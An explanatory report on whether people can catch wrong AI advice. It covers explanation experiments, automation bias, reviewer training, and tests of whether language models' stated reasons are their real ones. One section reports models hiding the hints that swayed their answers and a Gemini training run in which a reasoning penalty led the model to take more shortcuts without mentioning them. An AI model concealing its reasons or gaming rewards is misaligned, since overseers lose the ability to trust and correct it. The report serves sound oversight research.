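ASIC wants someone in the firm to understand a tool's rules, but an FCA experiment suggests that showing people a rule can make them worse at spotting a bad one. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 British adults to judge five invented credit decisions, three of them wrong. The participants were ordinary consumers who imagined themselves as the applicant. Each saw the applicant's details and one of four explanations, assigned at random.

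More than 90% of each group recognised the two correct decisions. The table shows the share who successfully challenged each wrong decision and the share who felt confident that they could challenge one.

| Explanation | Wrong fact in the data | One fact given too much weight | Relevant facts ignored | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data available to the algorithm, used or not | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
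| Only the facts it used, with their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| The facts it used, with importance, sources and averages | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, plus the exact rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

Adding the exact rule to an otherwise identical explanation cut the share of people who caught the overweighted fact from 71% to 59%. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who can see the rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense. The experiment didn't test this hypothesis, but it fits the pension switch's first reviewer, who confirmed every figure and signed.

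People with more information about the algorithm's logic were more confident but did worse. A firm that chooses explanations by asking its reviewers which ones they find useful could therefore pick the worst ones.

Reviewers may still benefit from knowing the rules. The reviewer who caught the pension error needed to know both the rule and the gap in the questionnaire, but nobody in the FCA's experiment saw the rule together with a list of the facts it ignored. The explanation that did best was the only one that mentioned unused data, and about half of the participants given it still missed the error when the algorithm ignored an income of £280,000. Someone should test showing the rule and the list of gaps side by side, preferably with staff who know lending. Each kind of error appeared in only one case, so the sizes of these effects may depend partly on those cases.

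### Earlier findings and newer ones

Researchers had reasons to doubt explanations before language models became common. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), cited by Belton and colleagues, found that transparency in a model doesn't always help, and that more information can make its mistakes harder to detect. The FCA's results are largely consistent with this, except that slightly more people caught the simple data error with two of the fuller explanations, perhaps because those explanations listed fewer facts to look through.

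Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations can increase overreliance, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Newer results are mixed. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed a system's predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, though the most persuasive explanations had less effect. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI model's help, and adding a language model's written analysis didn't significantly change their accuracy or how often they accepted wrong predictions. Overall, the claim that explanations increase overreliance has less support than the finding that most explanations don't help people tell right advice from wrong.

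Explanations that highlight parts of a medical image have produced similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. Chanda and colleagues cite another study, in which heatmaps made radiologists quicker to accept both right and wrong diagnoses. No experiment described here contradicts Jabbour's result, and the eye-tracking results from London are consistent with it.

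Later results are also consistent with the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *AI Consilium* reports two randomised trials, from 2025 and 2026, in which AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI still didn't clearly beat the AI alone. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, and the dermatology doctors were no more accurate than the model that advised them. In each case the doctors rejected enough good advice to cancel the gains from catching bad advice.

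That weakens the case for defending sign-off on grounds of accuracy alone. But these experiments mostly give the person and the machine the same short case, whereas a pension reviewer can telephone the client to learn more. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied real small-business loans and found that officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions drew on more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database. The data are observational, so other differences between the loans may explain part of the pattern.

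### The cost of checking

Explanations do sometimes work. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for cases in which explanations led to more efficient use of AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues emphasise effort as the reason. A reviewer can accept the advice, check it, or work out the answer from scratch. An explanation helps when it makes checking take much less effort than redoing the work, because then people do check.

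Suppose 4% of a tool's advice is wrong, and a reviewer can only check a file by redoing it, which takes ten minutes. Even if this check catches every error, the reviewer spends 250 minutes for each one found. If an explanation cuts the check to one minute, that falls to 25 minutes. A bored or busy reviewer might do one-minute checks all day but will soon give up on ten-minute ones.

In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants without such help had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many still tried to regrade every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

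The court assistant probably succeeded because it did the searching. Someone checking whether a debt was assigned to the company now suing can compare one quoted line with the filing instead of going through the whole bundle, and can quickly see if the quotation is wrong.

Lawyers using legal research tools often face the same problem as the doctors who trusted an irrelevant passage. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One described tools that cite real cases for principles the cases don't contain. A lawyer has to read the case to discover this, so the citation saves very little work but makes the answer look finished.

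Whether an explanation helps depends mostly on whether the reviewer can use it to verify the answer. A weight such as "fee saving: high importance" does not help the reviewer check whether the client should switch funds. A quotation from the old fund's terms, stating that the insurance ends when the client leaves, lets the reviewer check the fact that decides the case. The quotation would allow this check even if the model had not relied on it, so whether a stated reason is the model's actual reason is a separate question.

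This approach handles omissions badly, because a quotation can confirm what a document says but can't show that the system has overlooked a fact. The FCA's participants had the most trouble with this type of error. To catch it, a reviewer still needs knowledge from outside the tool, as in the pension case.

The account based on the effort of checking fits these results, but the good fit is partly due to hindsight. The trials of professionals described above were not designed to vary only the effort of checking. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would come close, pairing right and wrong answers with sources that support the answer, only match its topic, or contradict it. Until someone runs that experiment, firms should treat the account as a good working guide to which explanations to try.

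### What the experiments cannot show

The participants in these studies didn't have to sign anything, and no client could sue them. Personnel staff in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned about €6 on average. Real liability might make reviewers more careful, but it might also make them follow the system more closely, because a reviewer who overrides good advice has to defend that decision alone, while one who approves bad advice can blame the software. The experiments don't show which prediction is right, and the answer may well differ between a hospital and an insurer.

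Errors were also far more common in these experiments than a working reviewer would expect. Three of the FCA's five decisions were wrong, as were two of the six recommendations in the simulated ward. Researchers include this many errors to get enough data. The 77 radiologists who had GPT-4's help made 1,540 assessments. With an error rate of 1%, only about 15 of those would have involved wrong advice, too few to compare three kinds of explanation. But catch rates are probably higher in the laboratory than in real work, because people who see an error in every third case have more reason to stay alert than someone who has just approved 99 correct files in a row.

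A half-hour experiment also can't show what happens over months. Reviewers might learn a system's weaknesses or come to trust it too much, depending largely on whether they find out when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy within a few rounds when the experimenters told them the right answers. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare in realistic settings, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they lacked it. For example, a client may not discover for ten years that a pension switch ended their disability insurance, and the reviewer may never hear about it.

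Reviewers may fail to catch wrong advice even with evidence in front of them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports an experiment in which an AI system wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of how reliable they thought the system was.

Field experiments avoid some of these problems, but they are scarce. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes one in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when urged to evaluate an AI system's recommendations critically. The experiment changed the officers' instructions, not the system's explanations.

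## Tests of whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

A reviewer judging an AI system's recommendation critically will usually start with the reasons given for it. A language model generates both the recommendation and the reasons as text, and the reasons can be fluent and sensible without having affected the recommendation.

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the output. Suppose a model advises a client to switch pension funds because annual fees will fall by $800. The file also contains a note from a previous adviser who liked the new fund, and without that note the model would have advised the client to stay. The $800 figure is correct, but the explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the note. Researchers detect such omissions by changing the question and seeing how the answer changes, since a reviewer can't find them by reading the explanation, however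 carefully.

### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced the main method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a hint to a question, such as the opinion of a supposed expert, to favour a particular answer. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the models' answers shifted systematically towards the hint, but their step-by-step explanations never mentioned it.

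To turn this into a count, later researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. Among the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, they record how often its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. They have to be fairly sure that the hint caused the switch, so *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model gets right without the hint, and makes them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

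In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They added hints to questions and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a reviewer can't assume that a long rationale is complete.

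Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases it affected, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the difference. A firm should therefore be wary of any single faithfulness percentage that a vendor quotes.

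The kind of hint also matters a good deal. The table gives Young's results by two methods. The stricter one used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The looser one mostly searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, stricter method | Acknowledged, looser method |
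|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

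The top two hints are closest to what an advice file contains, such as last year's recommendation or a senior colleague's opinion, and the models acknowledged them least under the stricter method. The gap in the professor row suggests that the models often mentioned the professor in their reasoning but then presented the answer as independent work. So a reviewer who sees "the previous adviser favoured this fund" in a rationale still doesn't know how much that opinion influenced the advice.

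These percentages cover only the answers that a hint changed. Young's written hints changed about a third of all answers, so on roughly one in ten hinted questions the model followed the hint without acknowledging this in its reasoning.

Some researchers object to the test itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible in some cases, because every explanation leaves something out, and a hint might only lead a model to an argument that then determines its answer. Young also cites Lanham and colleagues, who tested the reasoning more directly by cutting it short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the final answer changed. How much the answer depended on the written steps varied substantially from task to task, so written reasoning does sometimes affect the answer. But a reviewer who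 sees only one letter can't tell whether it did in that case.

### What reaches the reviewer

Most of these tests examine a model's written reasoning, but a reviewer often sees only the final answer. Young searched both for words connected with the hint. On average, the words appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the answer 28.6% of the time. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search is a crude measure, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

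A firm may not be able to give its reviewers a model's written reasoning, either because it is hidden or because the model did not write it out. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models provide summaries and hide the original text, and some of Anthropic's models omit the reasoning by default. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, though not by design (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

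The hint test usually puts the hint in the question, whereas an advice system reads emails, notes and statements. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared the two placements on 15 models with downloadable weights. They planted identically worded signs of a person's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in material from a software tool. Among the answers that matched the preference, they counted how often the model's reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to it.

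All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the preference came through the tool than when it came in the user's message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between the tool and the user's message for only seven of them, and sometimes only because their reasoning became less open about preferences in the user's message.

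Suppose a client's emails are full of excitement about technology shares. A model might recommend more shares because of that excitement but give the client's age and income as its reasons. The influence may be proper, since advice should take account of what a client wants. But the reviewer needs to know about it, because a client who is excited about shares may not be able to bear losses.

A model can also depart from a document while its reasoning looks responsible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) asked models to stay faithful to a source. With what the paper calls opposing sources, a Claude model argued in 65.1% of its reasoning that the source was misinformation before giving an answer that departed from it. That may be good behaviour when the source is a hoax, but when it is the client's fund agreement, the reviewer needs to know the agreement's terms.

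### A training accident at Google

Google reported in October 2026 that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut here is a way of earning a good score without doing the task properly. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

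According to Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same training. The model therefore mentioned shortcuts less while apparently taking more of them. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't reach the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. It was a small run and not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

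An advice firm could create similar pressure by accident. For example, reviewers might reject every letter that gives "this is our own fund" as a reason, and the firm might then train its model on their decisions. The letters would look better whether the model learned to stop recommending the fund or to keep recommending it but give reasons that reviewers accept.

### Reading a rationale as an argument

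A reviewer should therefore treat a written rationale as an argument for the advice, not as a record of what caused it, and check it as they would anyone else's argument. If the letter gives the client's balance as $200,000, the reviewer compares that with the statement. If it states that the new fund offers similar insurance, the reviewer reads the new fund's terms. The reviewer must also judge whether the confirmed reasons are strong enough to support the recommendation, and check the file for facts against it.

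Asking the model whether it relied on something is a poor way to find out whether it did. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models denied seeing hints in the questions, though the hints had demonstrably affected their answers. A follow-up question can still be useful if it produces a page reference the reviewer can look up.

### The counterfactual test

To find out what influences a model, a firm can change one fact in a case and run the system again. This is the counterfactual test. It needs no access to the code or the model's weights. With a language model it works as follows:

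1. Choose a fact and write down how the advice should change if that fact changes.
2. Make two versions of the file that differ only in that fact, which may mean editing several documents.
3. Run each version many times, because a language model may give different answers to the same file.
4. Compare the change in the advice with the change written down at the start.
5. Count how often the stated reasons mention the fact.

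Suppose a firm tests whether its model considers the insurance in a client's old pension fund. In one version of the client's file, switching funds would save $800 in fees, but replacing the insurance would cost $1,400. In the other version, the old fund has no insurance. The model should advise against switching in the first version and recommend it in the second.

The firm runs each version 20 times. The model recommends the switch 17 times when the client would lose the insurance and 18 times when there is none to lose. Yet 15 of the 20 letters for the first version include an assurance that the model has considered the client's insurance. The difference could easily be chance, and with a 95% margin the true effect is unlikely to exceed about 25 percentage points. The insurance should have reversed the advice nearly every time, so the firm knows that the model is mishandling the insurance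 and that the assurance is worthless.

The table shows how to read the combinations.

| | The reasons mention the fact | The reasons don't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice changes** | The explanation fits the model's behaviour on this point | The fact has a hidden influence |
| **The advice stays the same** | The reason may be decoration, like the assurance about insurance | The fact probably made little difference in this case |

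In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) show a model's explanations omitting a factor that influenced its choices. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender. After the swap, one explanation treated the older candidate's age as an advantage. Each explanation would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only one version of the question.

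Matton and colleagues also score how well a model's explanations match the facts that influence its answers. For each fact, they measure how far the model's distribution of answers moves when the fact changes, and how often the explanations imply that the fact mattered. The score is the correlation between the two. It is high when the explanations cite influential facts often and unimportant ones rarely. On medical questions, they found explanations that misrepresented which evidence had influenced the answer. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the method works on any model that a firm can query repeatedly.

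A test needs more runs to detect a smaller effect. Twenty runs of each version were enough to show that the insurance wasn't reversing the advice, but to reliably detect a difference between 85% and 90%, the firm would need about 700 runs of each version. Researchers who look for small biases run much larger tests. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 48,048 pairs of male and female résumés for each model. Running one client's file 700 times shows only how the model treats that client, so the firm also has to vary the files if it wants to know how the model treats its clients in general.

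Changing just one fact can be hard. If a tester changes a client's age from 60 to 30 but leaves 35 years of employment in the file, the model may react to the contradiction. The test can also miss a fact the model uses. Suppose the old fund has valuable insurance and a large exit fee, and either would be enough for the model to advise against switching. If the tester removes only the insurance, the advice stays the same because of the fee. Removing each fact separately, and then both together, would reveal this.

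The biggest limitation of these tests is that someone has to think of the right fact to test. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) sent models identical résumés under different names and concluded that finding the models' biases takes many probes from different angles. Nobody can do that for every file in a queue. It makes more sense for the tool's maintainers to run the tests before launch and after each change to the model, and to tell reviewers which facts it handles badly. A reviewer who suspects a problem in one file could still run a smaller test, if the firm provides a button for it.

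### Whether a sound justification is enough

One could argue that a reviewer doesn't need a model's stated reasons to be its real ones. A human adviser may choose a fund out of habit, or because a colleague praised it, and work out the justification while writing the letter to the client. The person who checks the letter signs it if the facts are right and support the recommendation, without investigating how the adviser chose the fund. On this view, it would be odd to demand more of a machine, since the client's money goes into the same fund whatever caused the advice.

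I think this is right about a single file, provided the reviewer has evidence from outside the rationale and looks for what the rationale leaves out, such as the insurance in the pension case. A reviewer who confirms the reasons, searches the file for contrary facts and finds the advice suitable protects the client as well as a faithful explanation would.

The argument is much weaker when several recommendations would be acceptable. Suppose any portfolio with between 50% and 70% in shares suits a certain kind of client. A model recommends an average of 65% in shares for men and 55% for women with the same finances, and gives sensible reasons for each portfolio. A reviewer could correctly approve every file. But if shares return 7% a year and the rest returns 3%, a woman who invests $100,000 would have about $22,000 less after 20 years than a man who invests the same amount. A counterfactual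 test that changes only the client's gender could reveal this pattern, which no single letter would show.

A human adviser might have the same bias, but the firm could compare that adviser with colleagues, which it can't do when one model drafts all the letters. A checked justification may be enough to sign a file, but a firm also needs evidence of what drives the model before using it on thousands of clients. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, is stricter about AI in general, arguing that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability and that AI shouldn't be made less scrutable to make it more capable.

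Sometimes the law requires an account of what actually influenced a decision, as Britain's safeguards for automated decisions do. An insurer might refuse a claim because of the claimant's postcode and then generate a letter citing a missed deadline. Even if the missed deadline were a valid ground for refusal, the letter would give the claimant a false account of the decision, and the claimant would spend the appeal arguing about the deadline.

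## Experiments on training reviewers and changing the review procedure

A reviewer who knows that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones still has to notice when the advice is wrong. A firm can try to help its reviewers do this by training them or by changing the review procedure. Training is probably easier to arrange.

### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

Two randomised trials in Pakistan tested doctors already trained in AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors worked through up to six written cases in 75 minutes. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The two groups took about the same time. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it.

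*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a test of similar doctors with bad advice, which Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases, but the researchers had inserted errors into three of the recommendations shown to half of the doctors. Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

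These averages understate the harm, because the model's recommendations were sound for both groups in three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the unadjusted gap on the other three was about 23 points. Consulting the model was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so. A doctor who never opened a recommendation couldn't be misled by it, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

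Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the result can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. But a firm can't treat 20 hours of general training as evidence that its reviewers will catch bad advice. The doctors had 12.5 minutes per case, about three times as long as a claims handler with 120 files a day, so lack of time doesn't obviously explain their poor performance.

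Experience in the subject seems to give some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

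*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and members of the public on tutoring decisions. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors were wrong in 66% of cases and members of the public in 75.5%. The two groups no longer differed significantly when the AI gave written reasoning.

### Learning a system's pattern of errors

A reviewer can't learn where a particular tool fails from a general course or from years in the profession. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can learn this by working with the tool. Online participants watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line and decided whether each was defective. They could accept the verdict of an AI system called Marvin or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. Participants couldn't judge for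 themselves whether an object was defective, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

Participants got feedback after every choice, and on average they improved. For one participant, Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that the colour didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. People did worse when Marvin's failures followed a two-part pattern, such as red squares and small circles, and generally when the objects had more features.

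Participants had the most trouble when some of Marvin's errors fell outside the pattern. In one version Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and on 15% of the rest, and the share of participants who chose the best action stayed close to 50%. The payments may help explain this. Outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's verdict earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed there. One wrong verdict cost as much as four right ones earned, so a participant could easily conclude that Marvin was unreliable everywhere.

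The results probably overstate how well people learn, because Bansal and colleagues discarded the worst-scoring quarter of participants and showed the rest the correct answer right after each decision. Still, they suggest that reviewers who get feedback can learn the weaknesses of a decision tree, whose errors follow its rules. A language model that changes its advice when the wording changes is more like the version with scattered errors.

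An update to an AI system can make a reviewer's knowledge of it out of date. Bansal and colleagues report from a companion study that switching to a more accurate model can make a person and the AI less accurate as a team, if the new model makes errors where people have learned to trust the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short version of that study, is about how to keep an updated system compatible with its users' expectations.

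Imagine that the pension tool gets 40 cases in 1,000 wrong, all involving insurance, and that a reviewer has learned to check for insurance and catches all 40. An update then fixes the insurance problem but causes the tool to mishandle exit fees, so 20 other clients get bad advice. The tool now makes half as many errors, but the reviewer is still checking for insurance and misses all 20.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Here that is 940 of 960, or 98%, but the other 20 cases include every error that now reaches a client. Reviewers would learn more from a list of the kinds of case that only the new version gets wrong.

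### Teaching the pattern in words

A firm doesn't have to wait for its reviewers to find the pattern. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to find it from data and teach it as plain-language rules. The rules come from three steps:

1. People do the task alone and with the AI, and the researchers record who was right and when people chose to use the AI's answer.
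2. An algorithm converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, as on a map. It then searches for areas where people would do better by changing their habits, either relying on the AI more or ignoring it more.
3. A language model describes each area in words, using examples from inside and outside it. The algorithm finds the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to deal with both.

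One area contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the absence of cars, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The algorithm then found a picture of a busy city street that fitted the description too well, and after two revisions the description specified a "clear and uncongested highway".

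Participants began with some practice cases and a "human-AI card", which described the AI's inputs, training data and accuracy. The card was inspired by Cai and colleagues' study of what medical practitioners need before they work with an AI system. For a task of spotting traffic lights in blurred pictures, the card listed an average accuracy of 78% for the AI and 72% for people, with a warning that the AI's accuracy was only 62% on pictures with one to four lights.

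The lessons came next, one for each rule. In each, the participant first judged an example and found out whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw the rule, with more examples and the accuracy of people and the AI on such cases. At the end, they repeated any lesson whose example they had got wrong.

The table shows average accuracy on the traffic lights and on a set of multiple-choice questions. Everyone read the card, so the comparisons show what the lessons and rules added beyond the card.

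| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, rules shown beside cases but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, after lessons and with rules shown | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 points. People who had taken them did better than both the AI and unaided people, a result found in few of the experiments on explanations. They also took 5.9 seconds a picture, compared with 7.8 for people without lessons. The lessons made no difference on the questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI was too far ahead of the participants on that task, and that its explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people could already see when to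 be careful. Displaying the rules without teaching them did not reliably help on either task, and may have done harm on the questions.

Participants who took a simpler course, with practice and feedback but no written rules, scored 80.4% on the traffic lights. The difference between this and 82.6% could be due to chance, so practice with feedback may account for much of the gain.

An advice firm could use the method if it had enough old files with known right answers. For the pension tool, it might produce the rule "if the old fund includes insurance, ignore the tool and work the case by hand". But the method would miss rare faults. When Mozannar and colleagues evaluated the algorithm, they required each area to cover at least 1% of the cases. At that setting, it would not produce a separate rule for a fault that affects 5 files in 1,000.

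In the workshops on AI grading reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts who had tried overseeing the system asked for insight into its capabilities and how it reached its decisions, and for a clear account of their own role. They were happier using the AI's known weaknesses to look for marks it had wrongly awarded than regrading every answer.

### What a competence test should measure

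People are poor judges of their own understanding. Those who feel sure they know how a zip works often rate their understanding lower after trying to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

An earlier experiment by Mozannar's group shows why a firm should ask its reviewers to explain where a tool fails. Participants had to describe, in their own words, the cases in which an AI model did much worse or much better than people. Only half did so accurately, and that half then performed significantly better than the rest.

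A competence test can therefore begin by asking the reviewer to predict what the tool will recommend and whether it will be right. Suppose two clients of the pension tool each have insurance that they want to keep and that would cost $1,400 a year to replace if they switched. Switching would save one client $600 a year in fees and the other $400. The tool will advise the first client to switch, because $600 is above its $500 threshold, and that client will end up $800 a year worse off. It won't advise the second to switch, which is the right result even though the tool ignores the insurance. A reviewer who knows only the threshold will predict both recommendations but think both are sound, while one who knows only that the tool ignores insurance won't be able to predict either.

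Reviewers who make these predictions correctly in a quiet room may still miss the insurance on page three of a real file. The second half of the test should use complete files, some sound and some faulty, with the usual time limit. Without faulty files, the test might not distinguish good reviewers from bad ones, as happened with Dratsch's radiologists when the suggestions were right.

Testing reviewers on cases where the AI's advice is right matters as much as testing them on cases where it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode 30.5% of the AI's advice, which would have earned them high marks on a test that rewarded challenging the AI. But about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Even if all the remaining overrides had led to right answers, the participants' accuracy would have been about 64%, compared with 75% for the AI alone.

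*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise whose format firms could borrow. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted an AI system and ranked them again. Recording both answers lets a tester see who corrected a mistake and who gave up a right answer.

A firm should repeat the test after any update that changes the tool's errors. It shouldn't give reviewers marks for attending a course or for being confident, since the more confident groups in the FCA's credit experiment were worse at catching errors overall.

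### Deciding before seeing the advice

Changing the review procedure may work even if reviewers' knowledge stays the same. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", steps that push people to think before they accept an answer. The 199 online participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with explanations, but misidentified that ingredient a quarter of the time.

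One forcing method made participants decide first and then let them revise their answer. Another hid the AI's suggestion until they clicked to see it, and a third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well participants found the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with explanations and a forcing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
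| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right across all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing methods more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly despite wrong advice, but people subjected to them still did much worse than people who never saw the advice. No forcing method was significantly better than the others, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having reviewers decide before they see the advice over a simple delay.

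Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. The figures imply a fall from about 72% to 67% in those cases, though this may be chance. If the fall is real, forcing raises overall accuracy only when more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong. In 1,000 files where the AI is wrong on 40, forcing would lead to about 8 more right decisions on the bad advice and 48 fewer on the good. Professionals who rarely make mistakes on their own would probably lose less accuracy, but a firm should measure the effect on files where the AI is right before it makes forcing compulsory.

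Forcing also takes time and annoys people. A 30-second wait on each of 120 files a day adds up to an hour, and a full independent assessment of each file could take most of the time the software was meant to save. Participants rated the forced versions as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy demanding thinking gained the most from forcing, but they were also the ones who liked it significantly less than the ordinary version. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving forcing for cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. In a pension firm, those might be switches out of funds with insurance.

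The evidence on professionals is indirect. In both the London intensive-care study and the dermatology study, all the doctors decided before they saw the AI's advice, so neither study can show how much deciding first helped. The intensive-care doctors rejected most of the dangerous recommendations, but the dermatology doctors often accepted wrong answers that seemed well cited.

### Warnings, written reasons and practice errors

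Qazi's team has since tested a change to the screen, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors trained in using AI worked on six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

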